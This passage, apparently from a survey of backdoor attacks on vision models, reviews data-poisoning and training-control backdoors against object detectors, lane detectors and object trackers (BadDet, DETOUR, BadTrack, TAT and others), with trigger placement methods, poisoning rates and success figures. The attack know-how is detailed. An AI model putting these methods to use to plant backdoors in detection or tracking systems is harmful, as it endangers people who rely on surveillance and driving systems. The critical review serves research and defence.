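Taking thousands of photographs is slow, so the same group looked for triggers in existing datasets (Wenger, Bhattacharjee and colleagues, 2022, *Natural Backdoor Datasets*). Many photographs show more than one object. If an attacker relabels every picture of a guitar next to a pair of jeans, and does the same for motorcycles and umbrellas, jeans become a trigger without the attacker editing any images.

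Not every object is suitable. It has to appear often, and alongside many different classes. To find candidates, Wenger and colleagues proceed as follows:

1. They draw a graph in which each class is a point, and the line between two classes carries the number of images that contain both.
2. They look for well-connected points, which are the possible triggers.
3. Among a trigger's neighbours, they choose a large set of classes that rarely appear together, so that the network does not mistake one of those classes for the trigger.
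4. They relabel the images that contain both the trigger and one of the chosen classes as the target class.

This method found wheels, jeans and chairs in Open Images, a large public collection, and jeans, chain-link fences and doormats in ImageNet. With 20% of the training data poisoned, networks trained on the Open Images sets gave the target label to 68% of images with the trigger. Their clean accuracy was 72%, compared with 79% without a backdoor. When the researchers skipped the third step, the figures were 63% and 58%.

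These backdoors are weaker than those triggered by worn objects, and a loss of 7 points might alert a victim. Wenger and colleagues excluded triggers such as hands and faces because they would activate the backdoor by accident, but jeans and chairs are also common. Their method is probably more useful for giving researchers test data, its stated purpose, than for a real attack.

### Four ways to corrupt a detector

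An object detector gives each bounding box a class and a confidence score, and discards boxes with low confidence. An attacker can therefore try to create a box, remove one or change its class.

*BadDet* (Chan, Dong and colleagues, 2022) defined four such attacks and tested them on Faster R-CNN, the detector from the stop-sign experiments, and on YOLOv3, which predicts boxes and classes in a single pass. The trigger was a half-transparent chessboard pattern 9 to 49 pixels wide, and the target class was "person". The table gives the range of success rates across both detectors and two datasets, PASCAL VOC and COCO.

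| Goal | What the attacker does to a training image | Images poisoned | Success |
|---|---|---|---|
| A person appears from nothing | Puts the trigger in a random place and adds a "person" box around it | 10% | 95–98% |
| An object becomes a person | Puts a trigger on each object and relabels it "person" | 30% | 59–88% |
| Every object becomes a person | Puts one trigger in the corner of the image and relabels all objects "person" | 30% | 47–76% |
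| A person vanishes | Puts a trigger on each person and deletes their boxes | 20% | 55–80% |

Creating a false object is the easiest of the four attacks because the detector only has to recognise the trigger. In the other three, the trigger has to outweigh the visible features of a real object. The attack on every object is the hardest because a patch in the corner must affect boxes elsewhere in the image.

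Chan and colleagues also tested the trigger on clean detectors, a control missing from the first video attack. Fewer than 5% of objects vanished, so the patch was not simply hiding them. However, the disappearance attack needed many examples. With "sheep" as the target class, only about 1% of the training images could be poisoned, and success on Faster R-CNN fell from 67% to 37%.

Chan and colleagues then fine-tuned the COCO detectors on clean PASCAL VOC images. False people still appeared more than 92% of the time, and real people vanished 51% to 63% of the time. The success rates of the two attacks that change an object's class fell below 19%. They think this is because the two datasets define some classes differently, so the detector learns new features for them.

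All four attacks are poison-only. Chan and colleagues write that the attacks can also work in the physical world, but their main experiments use only edited images.

### Making objects vanish

Deleting the box of every person in an image could attract attention. In *Untargeted Backdoor Attack against Object Detection*, Luo, Li and colleagues (2022) instead put a white patch on a few randomly chosen objects of any class and set the width and height of their boxes to zero. Human annotators often miss objects in crowded scenes, so a missing box looks like an honest mistake. This attack is also poison-only. Its 5% poisoning rate appears to be a share of the annotated objects, not of the images.

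The patch covered 1% of the object's box. Luo and colleagues measured mean average precision (mAP) on COCO, with and without the patch on the test objects.

| Detector | No patch, clean → backdoored | With patch, clean → backdoored |
|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN | 37.4 → 36.9 | 35.2 → 10.6 |
| Sparse R-CNN | 40.0 → 39.0 | 35.7 → 7.7 |
| TOOD | 41.7 → 41.1 | 39.2 → 13.5 |

The patch barely affected the clean detectors, so the backdoor accounts for most of the fall. Three other patterns worked about as well as the white patch. The researchers also printed the trigger, stuck it on objects such as scissors and a mobile phone, and filmed them with an iPhone. The detector missed the objects in the pictures shown, but the researchers give no success rate.

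*Attacking by Aligning* (Cheng, Hu and Cheng, 2023) hides objects from a detector without changing the training annotations. The attacker scatters copies of the trigger over the background of training images, so the detector learns to treat the trigger as background. If someone then puts the trigger on a car, the detector may treat the car as background too.

In YOLO detectors, this works through the confidence score. The detector divides the image into cells and predicts a confidence C for each candidate box. For boxes that contain no object, the correct value is 0, so the loss includes the term

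λ · Σ (C − 0)², summed over the boxes without an object

where λ is a fixed weight. Training lowers C wherever there is background, including the places where the attacker has put the trigger. The reverse attack puts the trigger on correctly labelled objects of one class, and the detector then finds that class wherever it sees the trigger.

| Detector | Images poisoned to make objects vanish | Objects vanish | A false hair dryer appears |
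|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv3 | 10% | 93.5% | 99.1% |
| YOLOv8 | 10% | 85.9% | 96.3% |
| Faster R-CNN | 100% | 77.0% | 91.9% |
| DETR | 100% | 50.7% | 94.2% |

The trigger made clean detectors miss at most 6.6% of objects and almost never made them report a hair dryer. Cheng and colleagues tested only objects that the detector had found without the trigger and whose boxes were at least five times as wide and as tall as the trigger. The results are therefore good evidence of a real backdoor.

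For the disappearance attack, each poisoned image contains five triggers, so poisoning 10% of COCO's 118,000 training images takes about 59,000 copies of the trigger. On YOLOv3, the success rate was 92.6% with 5% of the images poisoned but only 43.9% with 1%. Two of the detectors needed a trigger in every training image, which few attackers could arrange.

The hair dryer attack used only 0.16% of the images, but those were all the images with a hair dryer. When Turner and colleagues poisoned every image of a class, their classifiers failed on clean images of that class. The same could have happened with hair dryers, even though mAP fell by less than 1 point in Cheng and colleagues' tests. Because mAP is averaged over 80 classes, a fall in precision on hair dryers from 40 to 0 would lower it by only half a point.

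Both disappearance attacks did worse on most detectors in a later comparison, so an attacker who knows nothing about the victim's detector could not rely on either. In the COCO experiments of *BadDet+* (2026), Luo and colleagues' attack succeeded 28.7% of the time on the FCOS detector, 44.4% on Faster R-CNN and 97.9% on DINO. It also lowered the clean mAP of Faster R-CNN from 37.0 to 20.4, which any victim would notice. Cheng and colleagues' attack succeeded between 32% and 38% of the time, although a variant with randomised triggers reached 55% to 80%.

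### Many positions, sizes and goals

Each of these attacks has one goal, fixed before training. AnywhereDoor, which Lu and colleagues introduced in 2024, puts several goals in one detector, so the attacker can choose later whether objects should vanish or change class. According to *DETOUR* (Liu, Qiao and colleagues, 2026), it supports targeted and untargeted versions of both and can also create random false objects. *DETOUR* states in its text that AnywhereDoor's trigger works anywhere in the image, but contradicts this in its comparison table.

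They also group AnywhereDoor with attacks in which the attacker trains the detector and then publishes it. The same group includes BadDet, whose attacker only supplies data, so the grouping is weak evidence that AnywhereDoor's attacker must control training.

DETOUR deals with changes in the trigger's position, size and viewing angle. It attacks DETR, a detector that passes the output of a convolutional network to a transformer, which can relate any part of the image to any other. Liu and colleagues first trained a detector with an ordinary 50-pixel patch in the top left corner, then resized the patch at test time. The attack succeeded 87% of the time at the original size and about 70% at twice the size, but less than 10% when the patch was 10 pixels wide. A trigger seen from far away would probably fail too, because it would look small in the image.

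They solve this by varying the trigger during training. They photograph a mug from many angles and paste it into the training images at random sizes and positions, chosen anew in every pass through the data. To measure the effect, they slide the trigger across each test image in steps of 50 pixels and average the success rate over all positions.

| Goal | Fixed patch, trained position | Fixed patch, all positions | DETOUR, trained position | DETOUR, all positions |
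|---|---|---|---|---|
| All objects become the target class | 85.2% | 4.5% | 84.7% | 82.6% |
| All objects vanish | 96.7% | 16.2% | 97.7% | 90.6% |
| False objects of a chosen class appear | 100% | 27.4% | 100% | 99.6% |

Here "trained position" means the top left corner, the only place where the fixed patch appeared in training. Across all six goals Liu and colleagues tested, the average for all positions was 20.5% with the fixed patch and 91.4% with DETOUR, but the two were almost equal in the corner. The abstract also reports a 36.62% advantage in the default setting, which must come from the other two baselines, a blended cartoon and sine stripes.

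Liu and colleagues assume an attacker who controls the architecture and the training, and they poison 30% of the images for misclassification and 70% for disappearance. But the attack may not need that much control, because an attacker could vary the trigger's angle, size and position from image to image before releasing the dataset. Poisoning 30% of COCO this way would still provide about 35,000 variations. Chan and colleagues had already put triggers in random positions with a poison-only attack, and their success rates hardly changed.

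DETOUR presents a real mug as its trigger, but it trains and tests with photographs of the mug pasted into existing images. The pasted mug does not share the scene's lighting, shadows or focus, so the results do not show that a mug on a real table would activate the backdoor, although the paper's title calls the attack practical.

Another approach uses different triggers for training and for the attack. In *Twin Trigger Generative Networks for Backdoor Attacks against Object Detection*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) train one network to generate a faint trigger for the poisoned images and another to generate a visible trigger with the same effect. As in Saha and colleagues' attack on classifiers, the poisoned images do not reveal the trigger that the attacker uses later. Li, Liu and colleagues report that their poison-only attack reduced mAP by 70.0% with the visible trigger and by 84.5%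 with the faint one.

### A person under an umbrella

*CIS-BA* (Zhao, Lang and colleagues, 2025) uses the position of one object relative to another as the trigger. This relation is more stable than an object's colour and texture, which depend on the light and the camera. In the paper's main example, the backdoor activates when a person is under an umbrella, regardless of what the person or the umbrella looks like.

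They define the relation through the bounding boxes. The top of the person's box must be between the top and bottom of the umbrella's box, and the person's left and right edges must be between the umbrella's. A simple program can check this from the annotations. In COCO, it found 3,645 matching pairs in 1,779 images, or 1.5% of the training set. The attacker then changes the label of each matching person to "stop sign" or deletes their box.

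The attack needs no edited images, new photographs or control of the training, so an untrustworthy annotation company could carry it out. Zhao and colleagues note that earlier attacks that used a T-shirt as the trigger required many real photographs. However, the attacker depends on what the dataset already contains. Success levelled off only once about 0.9% of the images were poisoned, so the attacker would need more than 1,000 suitable pictures in a dataset the size of COCO.

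Zhao and colleagues fine-tuned YOLOv3 and YOLOv8 on the altered annotations and tested them on nine videos shot on an iPhone 13. The first six varied the lighting from indoors to strong sunlight, the distance from 1 to 17 metres and the angle through 360 degrees. On average, the detectors labelled the person as a stop sign in over 99% of frames in one attack and failed to detect the person in 98.8% to 99.7% in the other. In the remaining three videos, the umbrella moved around and the researchers swapped the person or the umbrella, and the average success rate was between 95.4% and 98.0%.

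They also counted how often the backdoor activated when the person and umbrella did not meet the conditions. The highest false trigger rate they report is 3.92%, but this is an average over three videos. In one video it was 10.99%, mostly because the umbrella was close to the edge of the permitted area.

The detector seems to use both objects. YOLOv3 makes predictions on several grids, and the backdoor appeared on a coarse one but not on a finer one. Zhao and colleagues think each cell of the finer grid draws on too little of the image to include both the person and the umbrella.

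Such a backdoor would be hard to keep secret in practice, since people use umbrellas whenever it rains, and a victim who used the detector on a wet street would soon notice that it failed to detect people. A standard test might still miss the backdoor. If the relation is also in 1.5% of COCO's 5,000 validation images, it appears in only about 75 of them, and the backdoored detectors' mAP was at most 0.9 points below normal.

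### Lane detection

A lane detector finds the lane markings in a road image, and a self-driving car can use them to steer. In *Physical Backdoor Attacks to Lane Detection Systems in Autonomous Driving* (2022), the attacker's goals include making the detector read a left turn as a right turn, and the reverse. The clean-annotation version requires access only to the data, where the attacker replaces 100 left-turn and 100 right-turn training images with poisoned ones whose annotations still look correct.

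The researchers measured error as an angle of rotation rather than using the usual success rate, because a detected lane can be slightly or badly wrong. On 50 images with the trigger, the backdoored detectors produced much larger deviations than clean ones, but their performance did not fall on the same scenes without the trigger. According to Wenger and colleagues, real traffic cones also activated a backdoor that the attacker had planted with digitally edited images.

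### What the camera tests leave out

The attacks with real or realistic triggers vary widely in what they require and in how their inventors tested them.

| Attack | What the attacker changes | Is poisoned data enough? | Test with real objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worn objects | Adds mislabelled photographs | Yes | Photographs of ten people, one phone |
| Objects already in a dataset | Labels | Yes | Existing photographs |
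| Luo and colleagues' patch | Images and boxes | Yes | A few example pictures, one phone |
| Person under an umbrella | Labels or boxes | Yes | Nine videos, one phone |
| DETOUR's mug | Images, annotations and training | Not tested | None, pasted photographs only |

The studies of worn objects and umbrellas, the two with detailed figures from new recordings, each used a single phone. A security camera or a car's camera has a different lens and resolution, and may process the image differently, so a trigger that works with a phone could fail with those cameras. Blurring a phone photograph reproduces only part of that difference.

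Zhao and colleagues' videos also total less than five minutes (17,100 frames at 60 frames per second). Neighbouring frames are nearly identical, so a 99% success rate over thousands of frames may reflect only a handful of separate situations. The lighting conditions did not include rain or darkness, although the trigger would appear most often in rain.

These tests also don't show how often an everyday trigger would activate a backdoor by accident. Zhao and colleagues measured false activations only in videos of a person with an umbrella, and Wenger and colleagues' clean photographs show ten volunteers without any of the seven objects. To find out, researchers would have to run a backdoored model for days in an ordinary place and count how often people accidentally activated the backdoor.

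## From 2022: object tracking

An object tracker follows whatever someone marks in the first frame of a video, even a kind of object that never appeared in its training data. Unlike a classifier or detector, it has no list of classes from which an attacker can choose a target, so attackers have instead tried to make it lose the marked object or to steer its bounding box elsewhere.

### How a siamese tracker works

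Most of the trackers that researchers have attacked are siamese networks, which process two images with the same weights and compare the results. One image is the template, a crop around the marked object in the first frame. The other is the search region, a larger crop from the current frame. Tracking works like this:

1. The tracker crops the template from the first frame and computes its features with a convolutional network, called the backbone. Most trackers keep this template for the whole video.
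2. In each later frame, the tracker crops a search region around the place where it last found the object, and computes its features with the same backbone.
3. It slides the template's features across those of the search region and measures how well they match at each position. The results form a score map, with one score for each candidate box.
4. It lowers the scores of candidates far from the centre, because objects rarely move far between two frames.
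5. It picks the candidate with the highest score. In most trackers, a second branch of the network, the regression branch, then works out the exact position and size of the box. The next search region is centred on this box.

Huang, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *BadTrack*, give the crop sizes for SiamRPN++, a widely used siamese tracker from 2019. For an object w pixels wide and h pixels high, the template is a square with sides of

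√((w + (w + h)/2) · (h + (w + h)/2))

and the search region is twice as wide. An object of 60 × 60 pixels gets a template of 120 × 120 and a search region of 240 × 240, so both crops include some background. The tracker looks only inside the search region. If its box drifts too far from the object, the object ends up outside the next search region, and the tracker may never find it again.

Training uses pairs of frames instead of whole videos. The software crops a template from one frame and a search region from another. If both frames come from the same video, candidate boxes that overlap the annotated box enough are positive examples, and all others are negative. If the frames come from different videos, every candidate is negative. The network therefore learns to classify whether a candidate shows the same object as the template. The training software computes these labels from the annotated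 boxes, so the dataset does not contain them.

Trackers are usually scored by precision and AUC. Precision is the share of frames in which the centre of the predicted box is within 20 pixels of the true centre. AUC is the area under a curve that plots the share of frames whose IoU is above a threshold, as the threshold goes from 0 to 1. This area equals the average IoU over all frames, and papers usually give it as a percentage. An attacker who wants the tracker to lose the object needs a high AUC without the trigger and a low one with it. As in the detector experiments, the control is a clean model's score with the trigger.

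### An attack on the tracker's features

Li, Zhong and colleagues (2022), in *Few-Shot Backdoor Attacks on Visual Object Tracking*, presented what they believe was the first backdoor attack on trackers. In this training-control attack, the attacker trains a tracker with an extra loss function and publishes the trained model for victims to download, so the results do not show what poisoned data can do by itself.

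The baseline, called the branch-oriented backdoor attack (BOBA), resembles ordinary dirty-label poisoning. In 10% of the training samples, it puts a trigger, a small black-and-white square, on the search region or the template and flips the label of every candidate box. When the trigger is present, the object becomes a negative example and the background a positive one. The paper's own method uses a feature loss. The table shows the AUC on OTB100, a standard set of 100 videos, first without the trigger and then with the trigger in the first frame only.

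| Tracker | Clean training | Flipped labels (BOBA) | Feature loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| SiamFC | 58.9 → 54.1 | 53.8 → 9.5 | 57.8 → 10.2 |
| SiamRPN++ | 63.2 → 61.6 | 54.9 → 21.0 | 55.7 → 12.8 |
| SiamFC++ | 64.1 → 59.8 | 60.8 → 57.8 | 62.7 → 18.8 |

Flipping the labels had no visible effect on SiamFC++. The trigger lowered the backdoored tracker's AUC by 3.0 points, while the same square lowered the clean tracker's by 4.3. Li and colleagues call the baseline ineffective, which is true only of SiamFC++. On SiamFC, the baseline worked about as well as the feature loss, though it did more damage to clean performance.

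They think the baseline fails when a tracker has parts that the flipped labels do not affect. SiamFC has only a classification branch, which produces the score map. SiamRPN++ has one more branch and SiamFC++ has two more, but the baseline changes only the classification labels. In SiamFC++, the regression loss on triggered frames differed from that on clean frames by 0.03 with flipped labels, 0.05 in a clean tracker and 0.54 with the feature loss. The explanation is plausible, but the three trackers also have different backbones and training data, so the number of branches may not be the only cause.

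The feature loss acts on the backbone, which all the branches share. For a search region x and a template z, with x' and z' as the same images with the trigger added, it is

L_f = ‖b(x) − b(x')‖₁ + ‖b(z) − b(z')‖₁

where b gives the backbone's features and ‖·‖₁ adds up the absolute differences. The attacker alternates between two kinds of training step. One raises L_f on the poisoned samples, which pushes the features of triggered images away from those of clean images. The other lowers the usual tracking loss on clean samples. Nothing in L_f specifies where the box should go when the trigger appears, so the attack is untargeted.

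This also explains why a single triggered frame can be enough. If the trigger is only in the first frame, it appears in the template but not in the later search regions. The backbone then extracts very different features from the template and the search regions, so the object no longer matches the template. The mismatch can last for the whole video because the tracker never replaces the template.

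A trigger in one frame was not always enough. On GOT10K, whose 180 test videos average about 100 frames, the AUC of the backdoored SiamFC++ fell from 70.5 to 35.8 with the trigger in only the first frame, and to 13.3 with it in the first 10% of frames.

The attack was stronger at higher poisoning rates. On SiamFC, with the trigger in the first frame, a clean tracker had a precision of 72.4%. The backdoored tracker's precision was 63.8% with 2% of the training samples poisoned, 31.3% with 4% and 11.1% with 10%. The feature loss rose from 0.5 to 8.5 over the same range, which supports the idea that the attack works by separating features.

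The attack also made some trackers noticeably worse on clean videos. SiamRPN++ lost 7.5 points of AUC on OTB100, 13.2 on GOT10K and 10.4 on LaSOT, a set of 280 long videos. A victim who compared the downloaded tracker with published results would probably see the drop. SiamFC++ lost only 1.4 to 2.2 points on the same datasets.

When the attack succeeds, the tracker usually follows the wrong object, or its box grows or shrinks until it no longer fits the target. Sometimes the tracker follows the wrong object for a while and then returns to the target, probably because the objects' movement has brought the target back under the box.

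Li and colleagues also printed the trigger, stuck it on an iPad and on a person, and filmed each with a smartphone. The backdoored SiamFC++ drew boxes much smaller than the objects, and by the end of the iPad video it was tracking something else. They conclude that the attack "remains highly effective" in the physical world, but they tested only two objects and report no scores.

### BadTrack: teaching the tracker to reject the trigger

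An attacker who can change only the data cannot flip the labels of candidate boxes, because those labels do not exist until training starts. In BadTrack, the first poison-only attack on trackers, Huang and colleagues get around this by choosing where to put the trigger in the training frames. There are three possibilities:

- Outside the search region, the trigger has no effect because the software crops it away.
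- On the object, the trigger becomes part of the template, and most candidate boxes that contain it are positive examples. The tracker learns that the trigger belongs to the object, which is the opposite of what the attacker wants.
- In the background of the search region, the trigger is absent from the template, and every candidate box that contains it is a negative example. The tracker learns that anything with the trigger on it is not the object.

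The attacker therefore puts the trigger in the background during training and on the object during tracking. *Attacking by Aligning* similarly hid objects from detectors by scattering triggers over the background of training images.

Huang and colleagues put the trigger above, below, left or right of the object, halfway between the edge of the template crop and the edge of the search region. For the 60 × 60 object, this is 90 pixels from the object's centre. The trigger is a chessboard with sides equal to 15% of √(wh), or 9 pixels here, so it covers about 2% of the object when the attacker later puts it on the object.

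The attacker is assumed not to know which tracker the victim will train, and trackers crop differently, but the differences seem too small to matter much. For example, the template of OSTrack, a transformer tracker, has sides of 2√(wh), the same as SiamRPN++'s for square objects and somewhat smaller for long ones.

In a dirty-label version, the attacker puts the trigger on the object and moves the annotated box away, so that the trigger is in the background of the new box. For the 60 × 60 object, the box would move by 90 pixels and no longer contain any of the object, which anyone who looked at the annotation would notice. In the clean-label version, the boxes are correct, and a person checking them is less likely to look closely at the background.

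Huang and colleagues poisoned 10% of the training data in both versions. At test time, they left the first frame clean and put the trigger on the object in every later frame. The table shows the average overlap (AUC on LaSOT) without and with the trigger.

| Tracker | Training data | LaSOT | GOT10K |
|---|---|---|---|
| SiamRPN++ | Clean | 47.9 → 44.8 | 68.3 → 65.9 |
| SiamRPN++ | Poisoned, correct boxes | 49.3 → 19.5 | 67.6 → 40.5 |
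| SiamRPN++ | Poisoned, shifted boxes | 46.9 → 7.2 | 66.3 → 13.2 |
| OSTrack | Clean | 68.1 → 67.5 | 85.3 → 84.4 |
| OSTrack | Poisoned, correct boxes | 68.9 → 17.5 | 86.0 → 35.5 |
| OSTrack | Poisoned, shifted boxes | 68.1 → 67.8 | 86.1 → 85.4 |

The trigger hardly affected clean trackers, so nearly all of the damage came from the backdoor. The poisoning also did little harm to tracking on videos without the trigger. The clean-label attack was weaker on GOT10K than on LaSOT for both trackers, possibly because GOT10K's videos are much shorter and give the box less time to drift away from the object.

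Correct labels do not hinder this attack, although they made attacks on image and video classifiers much harder. The attacker wants the tracker to treat the trigger as background, and a correct annotation already labels a trigger placed in the background that way. Each poisoned frame also shows the trigger beside a different object, so the trigger is one of the few things the negative examples in these frames share.

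Shifted boxes produced the stronger attack on SiamRPN++ but had no effect on OSTrack. OSTrack divides the template and the search region into small patches and processes them together, so each patch can influence every other. Huang and colleagues think this makes it more robust to wrong annotations, because it can learn from the whole search region, while a siamese tracker evaluates each candidate box separately. Maps of the image regions OSTrack relied on partly support this explanation. After training with shifted boxes, its attention stayed on the object even when the trigger was present, whereas after training with correct boxes the trigger drew its attention away.

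OSTrack also has an optional module that discards patches that look like background. The module made little difference to the attack, whose clean-label version lowered AUC on LaSOT to 17.5 with the module and 20.3 without it.

### What the trigger looks like and how long it stays

The choice of trigger pattern clearly affected how well BadTrack worked. On SiamRPN++ with correct boxes, the AUC on LaSOT with the trigger was 28.1 for a plain white square, 19.5 for the chessboard and 9.1 for a pattern of random colours. The same patterns lowered a clean tracker's AUC to between 43.0 and 46.3. The random colours worked best but would be the easiest for a person to notice in the training frames.

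The trigger has to grow and shrink with the object. When Huang and colleagues used a fixed size of 10 pixels, the attack was weak because the trigger was too small on large objects. At 20 pixels, it covered so much of the small objects that even a clean tracker did far worse. This would be less of a problem with a real sticker, which would keep the same size relative to the object as the camera moved closer or further away, but the BadTrack experiments use only digital triggers.

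Poisoning more of the data generally made the attack stronger, though rates above 20% began to harm performance on clean videos. The attack also worked when the tracked object was partly hidden or changed shape. On OTB100, the trigger reduced the backdoored OSTrack's AUC from 64.9 to 26.0 on videos with occlusion and from 66.4 to 23.1 on videos with deformation.

Unlike the attack by Li and colleagues, BadTrack depends on keeping the trigger in view. Huang and colleagues tested one attack with the trigger in only the first 1,000 frames after the template, and another with it in every second frame of the video. Both were much weaker than an attack with the trigger in every frame. Because the template is clean, the tracker can recognise the object again once the trigger disappears, if the object is still inside the search region.

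The surroundings also affect what the backdoored tracker does. It often switches to a similar object nearby, and if there is none, it may follow the half of the target that the trigger does not cover. Against a plain background, it sometimes keeps following the target, because even with the trigger the target resembles the template more than anything else in view. However, the tracker lost a white fox on a white background.

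Accuracy alone can hide the attack. VOT2018, another benchmark, restarts a tracker whenever it loses the object, and its accuracy score covers only the frames between failures. With the clean-label backdoor in SiamRPN++, the trigger lowered this accuracy only from 0.60 to 0.52, while the benchmark's measure of how often the tracker fails rose from 0.27 to 1.94.

### A tracker that adapts as it goes

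BadTrack was much less successful against DiMP, a tracker that continues to train part of its network on the video during tracking. After the clean-label attack, the trigger lowered DiMP's AUC on LaSOT from 54.4 to 49.6, while it lowered a clean DiMP's AUC from 55.3 to 54.7. The backdoor therefore accounted for about 4 points of the drop, compared with about 27 for SiamRPN++ and 51 for OSTrack.

Huang and colleagues suggest that online training protects the tracker. This is plausible, because a tracker that updates its model of the object could learn from the first few triggered frames that the object now has a chessboard on it. However, DiMP also differs in its input. It takes several frames and does not crop them into a small template and a larger search region, so BadTrack's rule for placing the trigger may not suit it. Repeating the test with DiMP's online updates switched off during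 tracking could separate the two explanations.

### Is the poison-only attack as strong?

Huang and colleagues compare the shifted-box version of BadTrack with the feature-loss attack on SiamRPN++ and conclude that BadTrack is better overall. With the trigger, the trackers' AUC on LaSOT was similar, 7.2 for BadTrack and 5.6 for the feature-loss attack, but the two figures come from different tests.

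| | Feature loss | BadTrack, shifted boxes | BadTrack, correct boxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacker controls | Training | Data | Data |
| Frames with the trigger | First 10%, including the template | All except the first | All except the first |
| AUC without the trigger, clean tracker | 48.8 | 47.9 | 47.9 |
| AUC without the trigger, backdoored tracker | 38.4 | 46.9 | 49.3 |
| AUC with the trigger, backdoored tracker | 5.6 | 7.2 | 19.5 |

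The figures for the feature loss match those that Li and colleagues had published for a trigger in the first 10% of frames. LaSOT's videos have about 2,500 frames on average, so Li and colleagues' trigger was in about 250 frames per video, while BadTrack's was in nearly all 2,500. With a trigger in only the first frame, the feature-loss attack still reduced AUC to 7.4, almost the same as BadTrack with a trigger in every frame after the first. The version of BadTrack with shifted boxes also fails on OSTrack, and the version with correct boxes is clearly weaker on SiamRPN++.

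Unlike the feature-loss attack, BadTrack needs no control over the training. It also lowers the tracker's clean AUC by about 1 point or less, compared with 10 for the feature-loss attack. Clean AUC is measured without the trigger, so the difference in frames does not affect this comparison. Both attacks still worked after colour changes to the video or fine-tuning on a small share of clean data.

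The more suitable attack depends on when the attacker can show the trigger. Someone who wants a security camera to lose them could use the feature-loss attack by wearing the trigger while an operator selects them and then taking it off. BadTrack suits someone who can put the trigger on only after tracking has started. The simplest plan would be to wear the trigger the whole time, which would put it in the template and every search region. Neither paper gives scores for this case, and the result is hard to predict because a triggered template might match a triggered object quite well.

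### TAT: making the box follow the trigger

The other goal, steering the box, is harder because the attacker has to draw the tracker to a chosen place as well as away from the object. Cheng's doctoral thesis, *Towards Reliable Visual Object Tracking* (2023), describes an attack called TAT that makes the tracker follow the trigger instead of the marked object. As in the feature-loss attack, the attacker controls the training. Cheng and three co-authors also published TAT as a journal article that year.

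A tracker compares the search region with the template, so a trigger in the search region alone has nothing to match. TAT therefore puts triggers in both. In every group of 20 training samples, the attacker changes two:

- In one sample, they add a trigger to the template and another to the search region. They rewrite the score map so that the correct answer is 1 at the trigger's position and 0 everywhere else.
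- In the other, they add a trigger only to the template and leave the labels alone. The tracker learns to keep following the real object until a trigger also appears in the search region.

The triggers are not a fixed pattern. A second network g takes a small piece I of the image and produces a trigger for it, which the attacker mixes in faintly:

I' = (1 − μ) · I + μ · g(I)

where μ is 0.2 for the siamese trackers. Because the two triggers are faint and come from different pieces of image, the backbone may give them different features, and then they will not match. TAT adds a third loss to correct this:

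L = −log( exp(t · s) / (exp(t · s) + exp(t · s₀)) )

Here t, s and s₀ are lists of features from the triggered template, the triggered search region and an unrelated clean search region, after two extra layers have processed them. The loss is low when t resembles s more than it resembles s₀, so training brings the features of the two triggered images together.

Cheng tested TAT on two siamese trackers, SiamRPN++ and SiamFC++, and on STARK, a transformer tracker. The thesis has results for STARK on four datasets, although Huang and colleagues describe TAT as tested only on siamese trackers. The table shows precision on OTB100, which is how often the centre of the tracker's box was within 20 pixels of the object's centre or, in the last two columns, of the trigger.

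| Tracker | Backdoored, no trigger | Backdoored, trigger in template only | Box on the trigger, clean tracker | Box on the trigger, backdoored tracker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SiamRPN++ | 85.2% | 81.6% | 15.4% | 97.8% |
| SiamFC++ | 88.7% | 81.7% | 18.9% | 99.8% |
| STARK | 83.4% | 80.2% | 0.6% | 99.8% |

On clean inputs, the backdoored trackers performed within 2 points of clean trackers. Each part of the method was necessary on SiamRPN++. Without the loss that brings the features together, or without a trigger in both images, the box was on the trigger only about 3% of the time. Without the samples that have a trigger only in the template, a trigger there alone lowered the tracker's precision on the real object to 52.7%, so a victim might notice the problem before the attacker used the backdoor.

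The high success rates depend on a trigger close to the object. In the main test, Cheng placed the trigger 40 pixels from the centre of the search region, which is 255 pixels wide. Further out, the trigger has to overcome the step that lowers the scores of candidates far from the centre. For SiamRPN++, the final score is

0.58 · s + 0.42 · w

where s is the score from the network and w is a weight that falls from 1 at the centre towards 0 at the edge. To beat an object in the centre, the trigger's score must be higher than the object's by more than 0.724 · (1 − w).

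| Distance from centre (pixels) | Weight w | Lead the trigger needs | Box on the trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 0.728 | 0.20 | 97.8% |
| 50 | 0.562 | 0.32 | 89.6% |
| 60 | 0.396 | 0.44 | 74.4% |
| 70 | 0.137 | 0.62 | 54.3% |
| 80 | 0.062 | 0.68 | 40.2% |

With this weighting switched off and the trigger placed at random, the success rate was 98.8%, so the weighting accounts for the decline. An attacker would have to bring the trigger near the object to move the box onto it. After that, the weighting helps the attacker, because the search region moves with the box and the real object is now far from the centre.

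The triggers are also large. They are 64 pixels wide in both crops and cover about a quarter of SiamRPN++'s 127-pixel template. Cheng acknowledges that people can see them.

To test the attack physically, Cheng printed the trigger on paper and ran the backdoored SiamFC++ on live camera video. The tracker followed a person until the paper appeared, then switched to the paper and stayed on it as it rotated, tilted and changed in size. Another version of TAT, trained with rotated, blurred, noisy and brighter or darker triggers, coped better with a moving sheet of paper on SiamRPN++. The thesis shows selected frames from these tests but gives no success rates. The trigger in the template was still digital, so the attacker would need to edit the image inside the victim's system. The attacker could try to avoid this by having a printed trigger beside the object when the operator marks it, but Cheng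 did not test that.

### Steering with poisoned data alone

*Poison-Only and Targeted Backdoor Attack Against Visual Object Tracking* (Gu, Shao and colleagues, 2025) shows how an attacker can steer a tracker's predicted box by poisoning the training data, without controlling the training process. In the dirty-label version, the attacker adds a pattern to the training frames and moves the annotated box to it, so the tracker learns to follow the pattern. In the clean-label version, the attacker puts the pattern on the real object and leaves the annotated box in place, so the tracker learns the pattern as part of the object's appearance.

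The clean-label version places the trigger on top of the objects in the training data, so that the tracker learns to treat it as part of the object and follow it. Huang and colleagues ruled out this placement because they wanted the tracker to reject the trigger. The same pattern can therefore attract or repel the box, depending on whether the attacker trains the tracker with it on the objects or beside them.

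Gu and colleagues try to control the size of the box, its path or both. They also compare poisoning random frames from many videos with poisoning every frame of some videos. The table shows results for SiamFC++ on GOT10K. The size ratio appears to compare the predicted box with the true one, since it stays close to 1 for a clean tracker. The slope appears to measure how fast the box moves along the attacker's path. The numbers in the headings are the attacker's settings.

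| Poisoned data | Size ratio at 0.90 | Size ratio at 1.00 | Size ratio at 1.10 | Slope at 0.1 | Slope at 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.05 | 1.06 | 1.07 | 0.05 | 0.06 |
| Random frames, moved boxes | 0.74 | 1.05 | 1.54 | 0.10 | 0.28 |
| Random frames, correct boxes | 1.00 | 1.07 | 1.35 | 0.09 | 0.15 |
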